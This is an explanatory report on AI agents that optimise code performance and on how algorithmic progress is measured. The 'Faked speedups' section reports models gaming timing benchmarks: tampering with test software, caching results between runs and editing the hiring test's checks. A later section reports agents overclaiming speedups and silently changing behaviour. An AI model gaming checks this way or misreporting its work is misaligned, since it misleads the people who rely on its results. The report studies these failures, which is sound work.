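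Suppose starting a kernel takes 10 microseconds and its calculation takes another 10. An AI system that makes the calculation five times faster reduces the total from 20 to 12 microseconds, a measured speedup of only 1.7 times. With a hundred times as much data, the total falls from 1,010 to 210 microseconds, a measured speedup of 4.8 times. The Stanford researchers therefore enlarged their small test problems and shrank the largest, aiming for running times of 1 to 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100.

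The chipmaker AMD addressed a different problem, which is that AI systems that time their own kernels will each do it slightly differently, so their results won't be comparable. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, the AI system only writes the code, and separate software does all the measuring. Without these two changes, a reported GPU speedup means little, though neither change shows how good AI-written kernels are.

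### Tests on real software projects

The hiring test fits in one file. A real software project can have thousands, and finding the slow part is often the hardest step. Researchers have built several tests from improvements that programmers made to public projects. They take the code as it was before an improvement and give it to an AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files by itself. They then compare the agent's speedup with the programmer's:

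speedup ratio = agent's speedup ÷ expert's speedup

One such test is GSO. An agent passes a task if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup, according to Epoch AI's *GSO*. The agent sees one sample program that uses the slow function, with instructions not to optimize for that example alone. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares GSO with 100 randomly selected tasks from a second test, SWE-fficiency.

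| | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 100 |
| Projects | 10 | 9 |
| Expert's median speedup | 2.43 | 3.57 |
| Median lines changed by the expert | 140 | 20 |
| Tasks where the expert changed code outside Python | 59% | 12% |
| Hidden performance tests | Yes | No |

The experts' speedups are much smaller than the 53,292-fold gain in the matrix program, but closer to what ordinary maintenance yields. The projects include widely used libraries such as NumPy and pandas, whose developers had already worked to make them fast.

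Agents did badly on these tests at first. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results from 2025. Agents passed fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks and scored less than 0.23 on the full 498-task SWE-fficiency test, where 1 means equal to the expert. They also fell far short of the experts on a third test, SWE-Perf, which uses 140 improvements from nine Python projects.

SWE-fficiency combines task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores a lot of weight, so the score of 0.23 does not mean that agents typically got 23% of the expert's speedup. If an agent breaks a program that the expert made 50 times faster, it scores 1/50 on that task. If it matched the expert on nine other tasks, its overall score would be 10 ÷ (9 + 50), or 0.17.

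Scores rose quickly. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25% on GSO, according to the test's own update (GSO, 2025). Deng and colleagues then got 39% on GSO and 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do.

### What held the agents back

Deng and colleagues didn't improve the model. They changed the information it received. Agents without help tended to miss the real bottleneck, to stop after the first modest gain, and to test their changes too narrowly. PerfAgent, the researchers' system, addresses each weakness:

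- It runs a profiler, a tool that records which routines take up the time, and gives the agent a short summary. Python's built-in profiler cannot see into routines written in C, so the researchers use one that can.
- When the agent says it has finished, PerfAgent measures the result and asks it to continue, up to five times. It keeps the fastest correct version.
- After each attempt it runs the project's tests that the change could affect.

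The researchers also tried some of these additions separately. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert, excluding faked results.

| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a standard agent program | 19.6 | 26 |
| Codex, OpenAI's own | 17.7 | 39 |
| Repeated attempts, timing only | 29.4 | 46 |
| Repeated attempts with tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Repeated attempts with profiler | 34.4 | 57 |
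| PerfAgent (all of these) | 39.2 | 74 |

Adding only the tests made agents correct more often but lowered their GSO score, possibly because they became more cautious. When agents also had the profiler, they attempted bigger changes and the tests caught more of the mistakes.

In one GSO task, for example, which involved replacing text in NumPy arrays, GPT-5.1's first two attempts added shortcuts for common cases and made the program 1.4 and then 2.4 times faster. Profiling showed that the program still spent much of its time creating a separate object for each piece of text, which no shortcut at that level could avoid. On its third attempt, the model wrote a new routine in C, which raised the speedup to 5.6 times, and on its fourth it removed a repeated length check, which raised it to 5.9. PerfAgent kept the fourth version because the fifth was slightly slower, whereas OpenHands had stopped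 at its first shortcut.

More attempts alone don't explain PerfAgent's improvement. When the researchers ran OpenHands five times on each GSO task and used the hidden tests to pick the best result, it matched the expert on 26.5% of tasks, at an average cost of $11.01 per task compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent. Agents still did worse when the expert's solution involved languages other than Python. PerfAgent matched the expert on half of the Python-only tasks in GSO and 32% of the others.

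### Faked speedups

An agent scored on measured run time can improve its score without making the program faster. Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped create GSO, found models that tampered with the testing software, fitted their code to the test data or removed features. They now have another AI model compare each successful change with the expert's and judge several times whether it is genuine, and they use the majority verdict.

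Deng and colleagues saw the same problem in an early version of their experiment. SWE-fficiency measures a program's speed by running it repeatedly, so an agent can store the answer from the first run and return it in the rest. The agent appeared to match the expert on 62% of tasks, but 18 of its 100 solutions were fakes, and most of these relied on stored results. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of fakes fell to three.

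Anthropic also received several fake solutions to its hiring test on the first day after release. They took fewer than 1,300 cycles, but in every one an AI model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic describes how this can happen without any obvious intent to cheat. The simulator supports several cores, but the test deliberately allows only one. A model writes code for several cores, gets no speedup, mistakes the one-core limit for a bug and "fixes" it.

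### Why checkable tasks go better

The hiring test is close to ideal for an AI system. The simulator gives an exact cycle count and the correctness test takes moments, so the model can try an idea, see at once whether it helped, and repeat this for hours. In a real project, timing measurements are noisy, the existing tests cover only some of the ways people use the code, and nobody has written down which of its behaviours other programs depend on.

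PerfAgent's results support this explanation, because better feedback doubled the GSO score of an unchanged model. Qi and colleagues cite a similar result from Garg and colleagues, who raised an agent's success rate on 81 performance problems in .NET software from 3% to 20% by having it measure its own changes. But a check helps only with what it measures, and the timing rewarded agents for storing answers between runs.

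### Agent fixes in public projects

On GSO and SWE-fficiency, researchers choose the problem and measure the result. Outside such tests, agents propose changes to public projects, and the projects' maintainers decide whether to accept, or merge, them. Among 71,677 changes that six agents proposed up to October 2025, Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 that aimed to make a program more efficient. The agents included GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

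Repeated calculation was the most common problem, accounting for 27% of the fixes, and the most common remedy was to store the result. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Half of the merges took no more than 1.2 hours.

To test whether merged fixes worked, Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of them. They timed the old and new versions 12 times each on three input sizes. They counted a fix as working if the new version was at least 5% faster on the largest input, the difference was statistically significant, and the speedup was at least as large as any the agent had claimed.

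| Result | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No gain of at least 5% | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |

The median speedup was 1.8. Results often depended on input size. One fix to a Java library replaced a search through every key with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where a key could be. The new code was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9% slower with the four keys in the agent's own test.

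The same fix also introduced an error. A binary search works only if the keys are in order, and the new code could miss a key if someone had added them in descending order. Of the 30 fixes, 14 changed the program's behavior on untested inputs, with no mention of the change. Ten of these failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function should handle and that the old version did handle. One change to a permission system let users perform actions that matched a broader pattern than before, which could be a security problem.

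The agents' tests would rarely have caught any of this. Only 11% of all fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that the old code also passed. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, although the original version took only 0.04 milliseconds.

Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had been submitted with a measurement. Only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, and 13 gave none. One database change made a query 80 times slower. These results cannot be compared with those for merged fixes, because the researchers chose the two groups differently and tested the rejected fixes less thoroughly. For most of the rejected fixes, an AI agent had to invent the test input.

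The 30 merged fixes are also a small, non-random sample. The researchers picked fixes that they could build and run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains disappear most easily. They didn't re-run human fixes the same way, so the study can't show that agents are worse than humans. Human optimizations fail too. In a study by Selakovic and Pradel that Qi and colleagues cite, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations slowed the program on at least one browser engine. The 2025 agents also used older models than those now available.

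### How maintainers decide

Faulty fixes could do harm because whether maintainers accepted a fix depended mainly on the project's history with agents, not on whether the fix worked. Maintainers accepted 33% of performance fixes in projects that had merged few of agents' earlier changes, compared with 84% in projects that had merged nearly all of them. They were no more likely to accept fixes with tests, and they asked for a measurement in only 3% of the cases they rejected.

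In one audio project, Codex proposed caching a sound's frequency data so that the program wouldn't recompute it every time a user zoomed in. The owner, who had been running the agent, merged the change four minutes later. The new code checks the cache but never writes to it, so the program still recomputes the data.

Maintainers turn down good fixes too. In the AI project crewAI, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the change was merged in 14 minutes.

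### The cost of checking

AI has made it very cheap to produce a candidate optimization. PerfAgent cost $2.88 per attempt and matched an expert on 39% of GSO tasks, or about $7 per success. Most of the remaining cost is checking the candidates. At the prices in the earlier break-even example, a day of a programmer's time spent checking pays for itself within a year if the faster program runs on one server, whereas four weeks of manual optimization needed 20 servers. If only 18 of every 30 fixes work, as in the re-run sample, the threshold rises to about two servers.

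However, a mistake in a permission system can cost far more than the servers, so this estimate works best for programs with thorough tests and a clearly defined output. For those programs, AI probably makes it worthwhile to pursue many performance gains that were previously too expensive. Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking correctness and simplifying the code Claude writes.

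### Whether AI-written code adds inefficiency

AI systems also write most of the new code at some companies, and if that code is slow, they create headroom as well as removing it. Qi and colleagues review studies with mixed results. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's solutions to 1,000 exercises from a programming website took 3.12 times as long to run as the reference solutions. Coignion and colleagues, also in 2024, found that AI solutions to exercises from the same website were faster than most human submissions. Both can be true if the reference solutions are much faster than the average person's. Niu and colleagues found no link between how efficient a model's code is and how often it is correct, so a model that makes fewer mistakes won't necessarily write faster programs.

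These studies used models that are now old, and short exercises contain few of the layers of reused code that slow down large systems. AI could reduce those layers or add to them. An AI system can write a small custom routine in minutes, which gives programmers less reason to adapt an oversized library. But when code is easier to produce, people are also encouraged to add more of it. BeInCrypto reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that the amount a typical engineer there merges each day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

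Even a change meant to improve performance can add a layer of software. In GitButler, a version control program, Copilot found that the interface looked up the user's name and email address separately for every item in a list. It wrote a new service to store the results for 30 seconds. Six of the service's 14 functions existed only to fit it into the rest of the program. The maintainer closed the proposal within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could store the results.

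## When is faster code a better algorithm?

Among the fixes that AI agents proposed for public projects, the binary search in a Java library comes closest to a textbook case of a better algorithm. To find one of n keys it needs about log₂ n comparisons, whereas the old code needed up to n. It was much faster with 600 keys but slightly slower with four. Whether a speedup counts as an algorithmic improvement therefore depends on the definition, and at least three are possible:

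1. **Growth:** the number of operations grows more slowly as the problem gets larger.
2. **Count:** the method needs fewer operations at a given size.
3. **Resources:** the program needs less time, memory or energy to produce the same result on the same hardware.

The binary search meets the growth definition. It meets the resource definition with 600 keys but not with four.

### The case for each definition

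The best reason for the growth definition is that its rankings are permanent. Once the problem is large enough, a method with slower growth is faster on every machine and in every language, however well someone tunes the other method. Faster hardware makes this advantage more important because people use the hardware to solve larger problems.

But people solve problems of a specific size, and a method that halves the work at that size is useful even if the work still grows at the same rate. The count definition covers this case without depending on the machine, and anyone can check a claim by counting.

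The argument for the resource definition is that users care about waiting time and the cost of servers and electricity, and operation counts can be a poor guide to all three. In Intel's study of the Ninja gap, a list-merging method that performed more operations ran 2.3 times faster. The resource definition also avoids separating a method from its implementation. Its drawbacks are that any tuning counts as an algorithmic improvement and that a change can be an improvement on one machine but not on another.

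### Seven changes to one program

The table applies the definitions to five changes from the matrix program and to two that Leiserson left out: lower precision and Strassen's method. "Operations" means multiplications and additions of matrix entries.

| Change | Slower growth | Fewer operations at n = 4,096 | Fewer resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler flags | No | No | Yes |
| Python to C | No | No | Yes |
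| Reordered loops | No | No | Yes |
| Parallel loops | No | No | Less waiting, same processor time |
| Tiling | No | No | Yes |
| Lower precision | No | No | Yes, if the user doesn't need the lost digits |
| Strassen's method | Yes | Yes | Depends on the implementation |

Few people would call the C program a new algorithm, since it contains the same loops as the Python program. But it executes far fewer machine instructions, because the Python interpreter needs many of them for each multiplication. If the count definition covered instructions instead of arithmetic, moving from Python to C would meet it. Whether some speedups meet the definition therefore depends on the unit being counted.

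Compiler flags usually don't change how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, but sometimes they do. With optimization turned on, Clang can replace a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes the same few steps for any n. The compiled program then uses a better algorithm by all three definitions, even though the programmer only set a flag.

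Whether parallel loops count as a better algorithm depends on the resource being measured. They made the matrix program 18 times faster but used slightly more processor time in total. The longest chain of steps that must run one after another does grow more slowly, from about n³ steps to about n², because each row of the result takes about n² steps and all rows can be computed at once.

Lower precision makes it unclear what counts as "the same result", because a program that uses four-byte numbers gives answers with fewer correct digits. Requiring identical digits would be too strict, because it would also exclude Strassen's method, which rounds differently from the textbook method, and the compiler flag that rearranges additions. The resource definition therefore needs a stated tolerance for error.

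### Counting memory transfers

Reordering or tiling loops leaves the number of operations unchanged but can change the number of memory transfers. In *Cache-Efficient Algorithms*, a later lecture in the MIT course, Leiserson introduces the analysis of memory transfers as a detour "into the realm of algorithms".

Gu's slides *I/O (Cache) Efficiency*, partly based on that course, describe the model. A computer has a fast memory that holds M numbers and a slow memory without limit. Data move between the two in blocks of B numbers (here B is the block size, not the second matrix). The model counts these transfers and ignores arithmetic on numbers in the fast memory. A count is Θ(g(n)) if, for large n, it stays between two fixed multiples of g(n). Big-O sets only the upper limit.

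In the original loop order, successive numbers from the second matrix lie in different blocks. If the fast memory can't hold n blocks, each block is evicted before the program uses another number from it, so the program makes a transfer at every step, Θ(n³) in total. With the loops reordered, the program uses all B numbers in each block it transfers, which reduces the total to Θ(n³/B).

For tiling, the derivation has three steps:

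1. Choose a tile of s × s numbers so that three tiles fit into the fast memory, which requires 3s² ≤ M. The largest possible s is therefore proportional to √M.
2. Loading a tile takes Θ(s²/B) transfers. This assumes that M is at least about B², so that the rows of a tile fill most of the blocks they occupy.
3. The program multiplies (n/s)³ pairs of tiles, so the total is

(n/s)³ × s²/B = n³/(sB) = Θ(n³/(B√M))

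In 1981 Hong and Kung proved that no other order of the textbook operations has a lower growth rate in this model.

The model predicts the behaviour of the 18-core machine fairly well. With blocks of eight numbers, it gives the 8.6 billion transfers that Leiserson measured for the reordered loops. With 32 × 32 tiles, each of the 128³ tile multiplications loads two new tiles, or 256 blocks, for a total of 537 million transfers. The measured number of misses was 416 million, probably lower because the level-3 cache has room to keep some tiles for later.

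Gu's model underestimates cache misses for the original loop order. The level-3 cache has room for about 400,000 blocks, far more than the 4,096 in one column, so it should have kept them until the program moved to the next column. But in the cache simulation, the miss rate was almost eight times that of the reordered loops, as if every block were lost before its next use. In the model, the cache can store a block anywhere, but a real cache can store each block in only a few places. Blocks exactly 32 KB apart compete for the same places, which probably explains the difference.

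### Does tiling improve growth?

Tiling performs the same number of operations as the reordered loops but reduces transfers by a factor proportional to √M. M and B are fixed on any one machine, however, so all three transfer counts still grow as n³. Tiling improves the growth only if M is also treated as a variable. Theorists treat it as one because cache sizes differ between machines, and the advantage of tiling increases without limit as caches get larger. Someone who cares about a single machine can just as reasonably call √M a constant factor.

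Whether tiling is a better algorithm therefore depends on what one counts and what one allows to vary. If tiling qualifies on these grounds, reordering the loops should too, since it reduces the transfers by a factor of B.

The advantage also depends on the problem's size. If all three matrices fit into the fast memory, any loop order loads each of them once, in Θ(n²/B) block transfers, and tiling saves no transfers. On Leiserson's machine, the matrices fit into the level-3 cache up to about 1,000 rows.

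### Cache-oblivious recursion

One objection to calling tiling an algorithm is that the best tile size belongs to a particular machine. The recursive version, which keeps splitting the matrices into quarters, has no such number. Gu writes its transfers as

Q(n) = 8Q(n/2) + Θ(1)

until the matrices are small enough to fit into the fast memory. From then on, a multiplication costs only the Θ(n²/B) transfers needed to load its data. The splitting reaches this point when the blocks have about √M rows. There are then about (n/√M)³ small multiplications, and each loads about M numbers in M/B transfers. The product is

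n³/M^(3/2) × M/B = n³/(B√M)

This is the same result as for tiling, although neither M nor B appears in the program. Computer scientists call such methods cache-oblivious. Frigo, Leiserson and colleagues (2012) proved in *Cache-oblivious algorithms* that a cache-oblivious method that is optimal for two levels of memory is also optimal for any number of levels. They also showed that the simple rule of discarding the least recently used data from the cache does nearly as well as the perfect foresight that the theory assumes.

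These proofs make the case for counting recursion as an algorithm stronger than the case for counting a tile size of 32 found by trial. The recursive method can be written on paper, proved optimal and used on future machines.

A program can still be slow even if its transfers grow at the optimal rate. In *Experiments with Cache-Oblivious Matrix Multiplication for 18.335*, Johnson tested a recursive C program of about 25 lines. Its speed didn't drop when the matrices outgrew a cache, but it was slow at every size. Johnson points to the plain loops for the smallest blocks, which used the registers badly. A compiler can't easily fix this, because even a 4 × 4 multiplication has 64 multiply-and-adds, which can be arranged in 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹. The transfer model leaves out constant factors, as big-O notation does, and here they mattered a great deal.

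### FlashAttention

The same question arises in machine learning with FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or part of one) to the others in a text. For N tokens, a program starts with three tables, Q, K and V, each with N rows of d numbers, and computes

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row, then divides by the row's total, so that the row becomes a set of weights that add up to one.

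S and P each have N × N entries, and a standard program writes both to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. With 8,192 tokens, d = 128 and two-byte numbers, each takes up 134 megabytes, sixteen times as much as Q, K, V and the output O together.

Tri Dao and colleagues introduced the alternative in *FlashAttention* (2022). Many researchers had already tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues argue that this often failed to save time because it ignored memory traffic. Their program loads blocks of K and V into the small memory on the chip, computes the matching piece of S there, uses it, and discards it.

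Softmax makes this difficult because the program needs a row's total before it can finish any weight in the row. FlashAttention keeps three things for each row: the largest entry of S so far, the running total and an unfinished output. The program subtracts the largest entry before taking powers of e, which prevents overflow without changing the weights. When a new block raises the largest entry from m to m′, the program multiplies the old total and the old output by e^(m − m′) and adds the new block's contribution to each. After the last block, it divides the output by the total. Apart from rounding, the answer is the same as before.

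*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes that the memory needed falls from O(N²) to O(N). *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the traffic to main memory as Θ(N²d²/M), which still grows with the square of the text's length but with a much smaller constant. With d = 64 and room on the chip for M = 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about 1/12. The first version ran two to three times faster than the standard attention code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can make memory traffic grow more slowly for all sizes of on-chip memory.

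By the count definition, FlashAttention is a worse algorithm than the standard one during training. A standard program performs two large matrix multiplications to compute attention and four more to work out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention has discarded S by then and must compute it again, so it performs seven multiplications instead of six, or about 17% more arithmetic. It is still faster because recomputing S takes less time than fetching it. By the growth definition, FlashAttention is better on memory use, which grows more slowly, but no better on operations, which grow at the same rate as before.

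### What carries over to new hardware

FlashAttention-2 (2023) divided the work better among the parts of a GPU, and FlashAttention-3 (2024) adapted the method to Nvidia's Hopper chips. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, describes the current version, which is for the newer Blackwell chips. Matrix multiplication is about twice as fast on Blackwell as on Hopper, but the units that compute powers of e on the B200, a Blackwell chip, are no faster. For a typical block of 128 × 128 entries, the matrix multiplications and the powers of e each take 1,024 clock cycles.

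Zadouri and colleagues respond with several changes, not all of which are improvements under the count definition. They compute some of the powers with a polynomial on otherwise idle circuits, which takes more operations. They skip the rescaling step when the largest entry has risen only a little, which takes fewer. They also overlap the multiplications with the powers, which leaves the count unchanged. Together these changes bring the program up to 71% of peak. It was up to 1.3 times faster than a version of Nvidia's library, although Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques and caught up, according to a blog post on *FlashAttention-4*.

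Further gains are getting smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report a variant that is 7.3% faster on average over 24 settings. One of its changes moves a division out of the main loop of the training step, where the work grows with N², into a preparatory pass where it grows only with N. This slows the growth of only a small part of the work, so the total still grows with N².

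This history suggests that we can roughly tell a method from its implementation by seeing what still works on a new machine. PyTorch's developers report that FlashAttention-3 didn't run on Blackwell at all, because the new chips lack an instruction it relied on. But all four versions of FlashAttention work block by block with running totals. By this test, that approach is part of the algorithm, and the choice of instructions is part of the implementation. The test doesn't settle every case. For example, the best block size also changes with each generation of chips.

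The same line of work now includes lower precision. FlashAttention-3 can use eight-bit numbers, and Zadouri and colleagues mention other attention programs that go down to four bits. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports that scaling the numbers separately in each block made FlashAttention-3's eight-bit errors 2.6 times smaller than those of a simpler eight-bit version. People using a finished model may never notice such errors, but during training they can build up. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* analyses how low-precision training with FlashAttention breaks down. If training fails, the faster code has not produced the same result under any reasonable tolerance.

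### Strassen's method at n = 4,096

Strassen's method improves an algorithm in the traditional sense. The recursive program needs eight multiplications of half-size matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven. Most of these multiply sums or differences of quarters, such as (A₀₀ + A₁₁)(B₀₀ + B₁₁), and further additions combine the seven products into the four quarters of the result. Each level of splitting thus saves one multiplication in eight. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a program can split 12 times before it reaches single numbers, which reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of

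(8/7)¹² ≈ 5.0

The growth falls from n³ to n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81.

The extra additions cancel much of this saving. Strassen's original version adds or subtracts blocks 18 times at each split. With all 12 levels of splitting, it takes 96.8 billion operations, only 1.4 times fewer than the textbook method's 137 billion. Stopping at 8 × 8 blocks and multiplying those in the ordinary way reduces the count to 54 billion, 2.5 times fewer than the textbook method.

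Adding one level of Strassen's method to the final, hand-written version of the matrix program would eliminate one multiplication in eight, but running time would probably fall by less than an eighth. That version takes 0.39 seconds, so doing fewer multiplications would save about 0.049 seconds. The method also requires 18 additions of 2,048 × 2,048 blocks. Each addition reads two blocks and writes one, so together they move about 1.8 gigabytes. If memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second, the additions take 0.018 seconds, which is more than a third of the time saved.

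Better implementation made the same matrix multiplication 53,292 times faster. Strassen's method in plain Python would still take more than an hour, even if its fivefold saving in arithmetic carried over fully to the running time. Much of this contrast comes from the slow baseline, however. Starting from parallel C loops, the remaining implementation changes made the program only 7.8 times faster, which is not far from Strassen's factor of 5.

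### How far a better method could go

Since Strassen, mathematicians have looked for the smallest possible exponent, the power of n at which the number of operations must grow. By 2024 they had shown that it is at most about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists a 2026 record that lowered this bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. If constant factors stayed the same, that would save 0.13% of the operations at n = 4,096, but it is still an improvement by the growth definition.

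Much larger steps followed within months. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. The proof didn't include a method, but Pass soon constructed one, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Like Strassen's method, Pass's uses a fixed recipe to multiply grids of blocks in fewer steps than usual, but the grids are larger. Pass calls it "galactic", a term for algorithms with constant factors so large that they would be faster only on impossibly large problems. It is a great improvement by the growth definition, but at any size people use, it is no improvement by the other two.

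On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the result also sets a limit for every n: any method for multiplying two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even without counting additions. By this limit, no method can reduce the textbook method's n³ multiplications by more than a factor of 2n^(3/4). The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact limit.

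| Rows (n) | Saving with Strassen's method | Most that any method could save |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.0 | 1,024 |
| 65,536 | 8.5 | 8,192 |
| 1,048,576 | 14 | 65,536 |

At n = 4,096, even a perfect algorithm could not reduce the number of multiplications by as large a factor as better implementation reduced the Python program's running time.

### Why the ranking can reverse

An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more as n increases, while the hardware limits the gain from a better implementation. The machine's peak speed caps the Python program's speedup at about 128,000 times, and this cap is roughly the same for larger matrices because the interpreter's overhead per step barely changes. The saving from Strassen's algorithm grows by a factor of 8/7 each time n doubles, without limit.

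The matrix size at which the ranking reverses depends on both gains. Strassen's saving in multiplications passes the 7.8-fold implementation gain over parallel C loops at 65,536 rows, where each matrix occupies 34 gigabytes. To pass a 53,292-fold gain, n would have to be about 2⁸². Each matrix would then have more than 10⁴⁹ entries, which no computer could store.

The reversal comes much sooner when the growth rates are further apart. Selection sort repeatedly searches the remaining items for the smallest one and makes about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, makes about n log₂ n. It needs 50 times fewer comparisons for a thousand items and 25,000 times fewer for a million. Beyond about 2.3 million items, it needs more than 53,292 times fewer, so a merge sort as inefficient as the Python matrix program would finish before a selection sort as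 well tuned as Leiserson's final version.

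## How measurements of progress treat faster code

The unit used to measure how quickly computing methods improve largely determines whether faster code counts. In the matrix program, running time equals operations ÷ (peak × utilization), and all of Leiserson's changes acted on utilization.

| Unit | Python version | Final version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 137 billion | 1 |
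| Seconds on the 18-core machine | 21,042 | 0.39 | 53,292 |
| Dollars, if the whole machine costs $1 an hour | 5.85 | 0.00011 | 53,292 |
| Core-seconds | 21,042 | 7 | About 3,000 |

A study that counts operations would find no progress here, while one that counts seconds or dollars would find a gain of about 53,000 times. The gain in dollars falls to about 3,000 times if the user pays for each core separately. Published studies use all of these units, and often call the result "algorithmic progress" regardless of the unit.

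### Classical problems

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting. They compared algorithms by how the number of operations grows with input size, which leaves out constant factors. Rewriting a Python program in C therefore does not count as progress. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices would count as a fivefold gain for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, although its extra additions reduce the real saving to 2.5-fold at best.

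In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) summarises Sherry and Thompson as finding that nearly half of algorithms never improved and only 14% improved faster than Moore's law. Sherry and Thompson's own summary is more favourable. On moderate-sized problems, 30 to 43% of algorithm families improved at least as fast as hardware, and that share is higher for larger problems. The 14% are the families with transformative gains.

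*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) measures progress in logic puzzles, board games, factoring, physics simulation, scheduling and machine learning, using different units for different fields. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to this progress as hardware had. Much of the data consists of running times or ratings for finished programs, so the share credited to algorithms includes gains from faster code.

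A much-quoted example comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took one minute in 2003. The report attributes a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and the remaining factor of 43,000 to algorithms, but the second factor covers everything that changed in the software, not only better algorithms.

In scientific computing, Matsuoka and colleagues describe an "Algorithmic Moore's Law", David Keyes's term for exponential gains in areas such as fusion and combustion simulation. They note that similar reports attribute gains to a combination of better solvers, lower precision and system software. They also expect limits to these gains. For example, once a method's running time grows only in proportion to problem size, there is little room to slow that growth further.

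Chess allows a cleaner separation of software from hardware, because a new program can play with the computing power of an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its time. Its rating was about 3,400 on a modern computer and still about 3,000 with the computing power of a 300-megahertz PC from 1997. That year, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish would drop to Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994.

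In this comparison, every gain at a fixed thinking time counts as progress in software. Some of that progress comes from better search, which wastes less time on bad moves, and some from code that examines more positions per second. A match with a fixed number of positions per move would remove the second advantage. Hardware also helped indirectly, since volunteers improve Stockfish by running millions of test games on modern computers, which a programmer in 1994 couldn't have done.

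### AI training and AI prices

Most studies of progress in AI training count the arithmetic operations needed to reach a fixed result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI introduced this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

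Neither number includes gains from faster code, because higher utilization shortens a training run without changing how many operations it performs. FlashAttention would count as slightly negative progress because it does extra arithmetic.

The 22,000-fold estimate also now looks too simple because the gain depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without individual improvements and could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of it came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as runs get larger. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) puts the total gain at only about 155-fold for small runs of about 10¹⁸ operations.

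Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes how this way of measuring can show algorithmic progress in years when nobody improved an algorithm. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards only built larger ones, transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and the measurement would have shown progress every year.

Prices reflect much more than faster code. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while the average rate would have produced a 47-fold drop, so a single threshold can be a poor guide to the trend.

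These are the costs of using finished models, and they fall because chips get cheaper, utilization rises, smaller models do the same job, and competition cuts profit margins. An earlier estimate that Byrnes quotes removes some of these causes by looking only at openly available models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about threefold a year. Faster code still contributes to it, but Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output.

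| Measurement | Unit | Does faster code count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherry and Thompson | Growth in the number of operations | No |
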